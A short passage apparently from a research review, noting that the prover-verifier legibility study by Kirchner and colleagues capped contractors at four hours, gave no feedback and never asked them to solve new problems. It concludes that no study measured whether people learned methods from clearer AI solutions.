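No study described here measured retention after training a system to be easier to follow. Only the prover-verifier study tested people in these training experiments, and its design discouraged learning. Kirchner and colleagues limited each contractor to four hours of work so that learning and fatigue would not affect the results, and did not tell contractors which judgments were right. They also never asked contractors to solve a new problem themselves, so the results do not show whether anyone learned a method from the clearer solutions.
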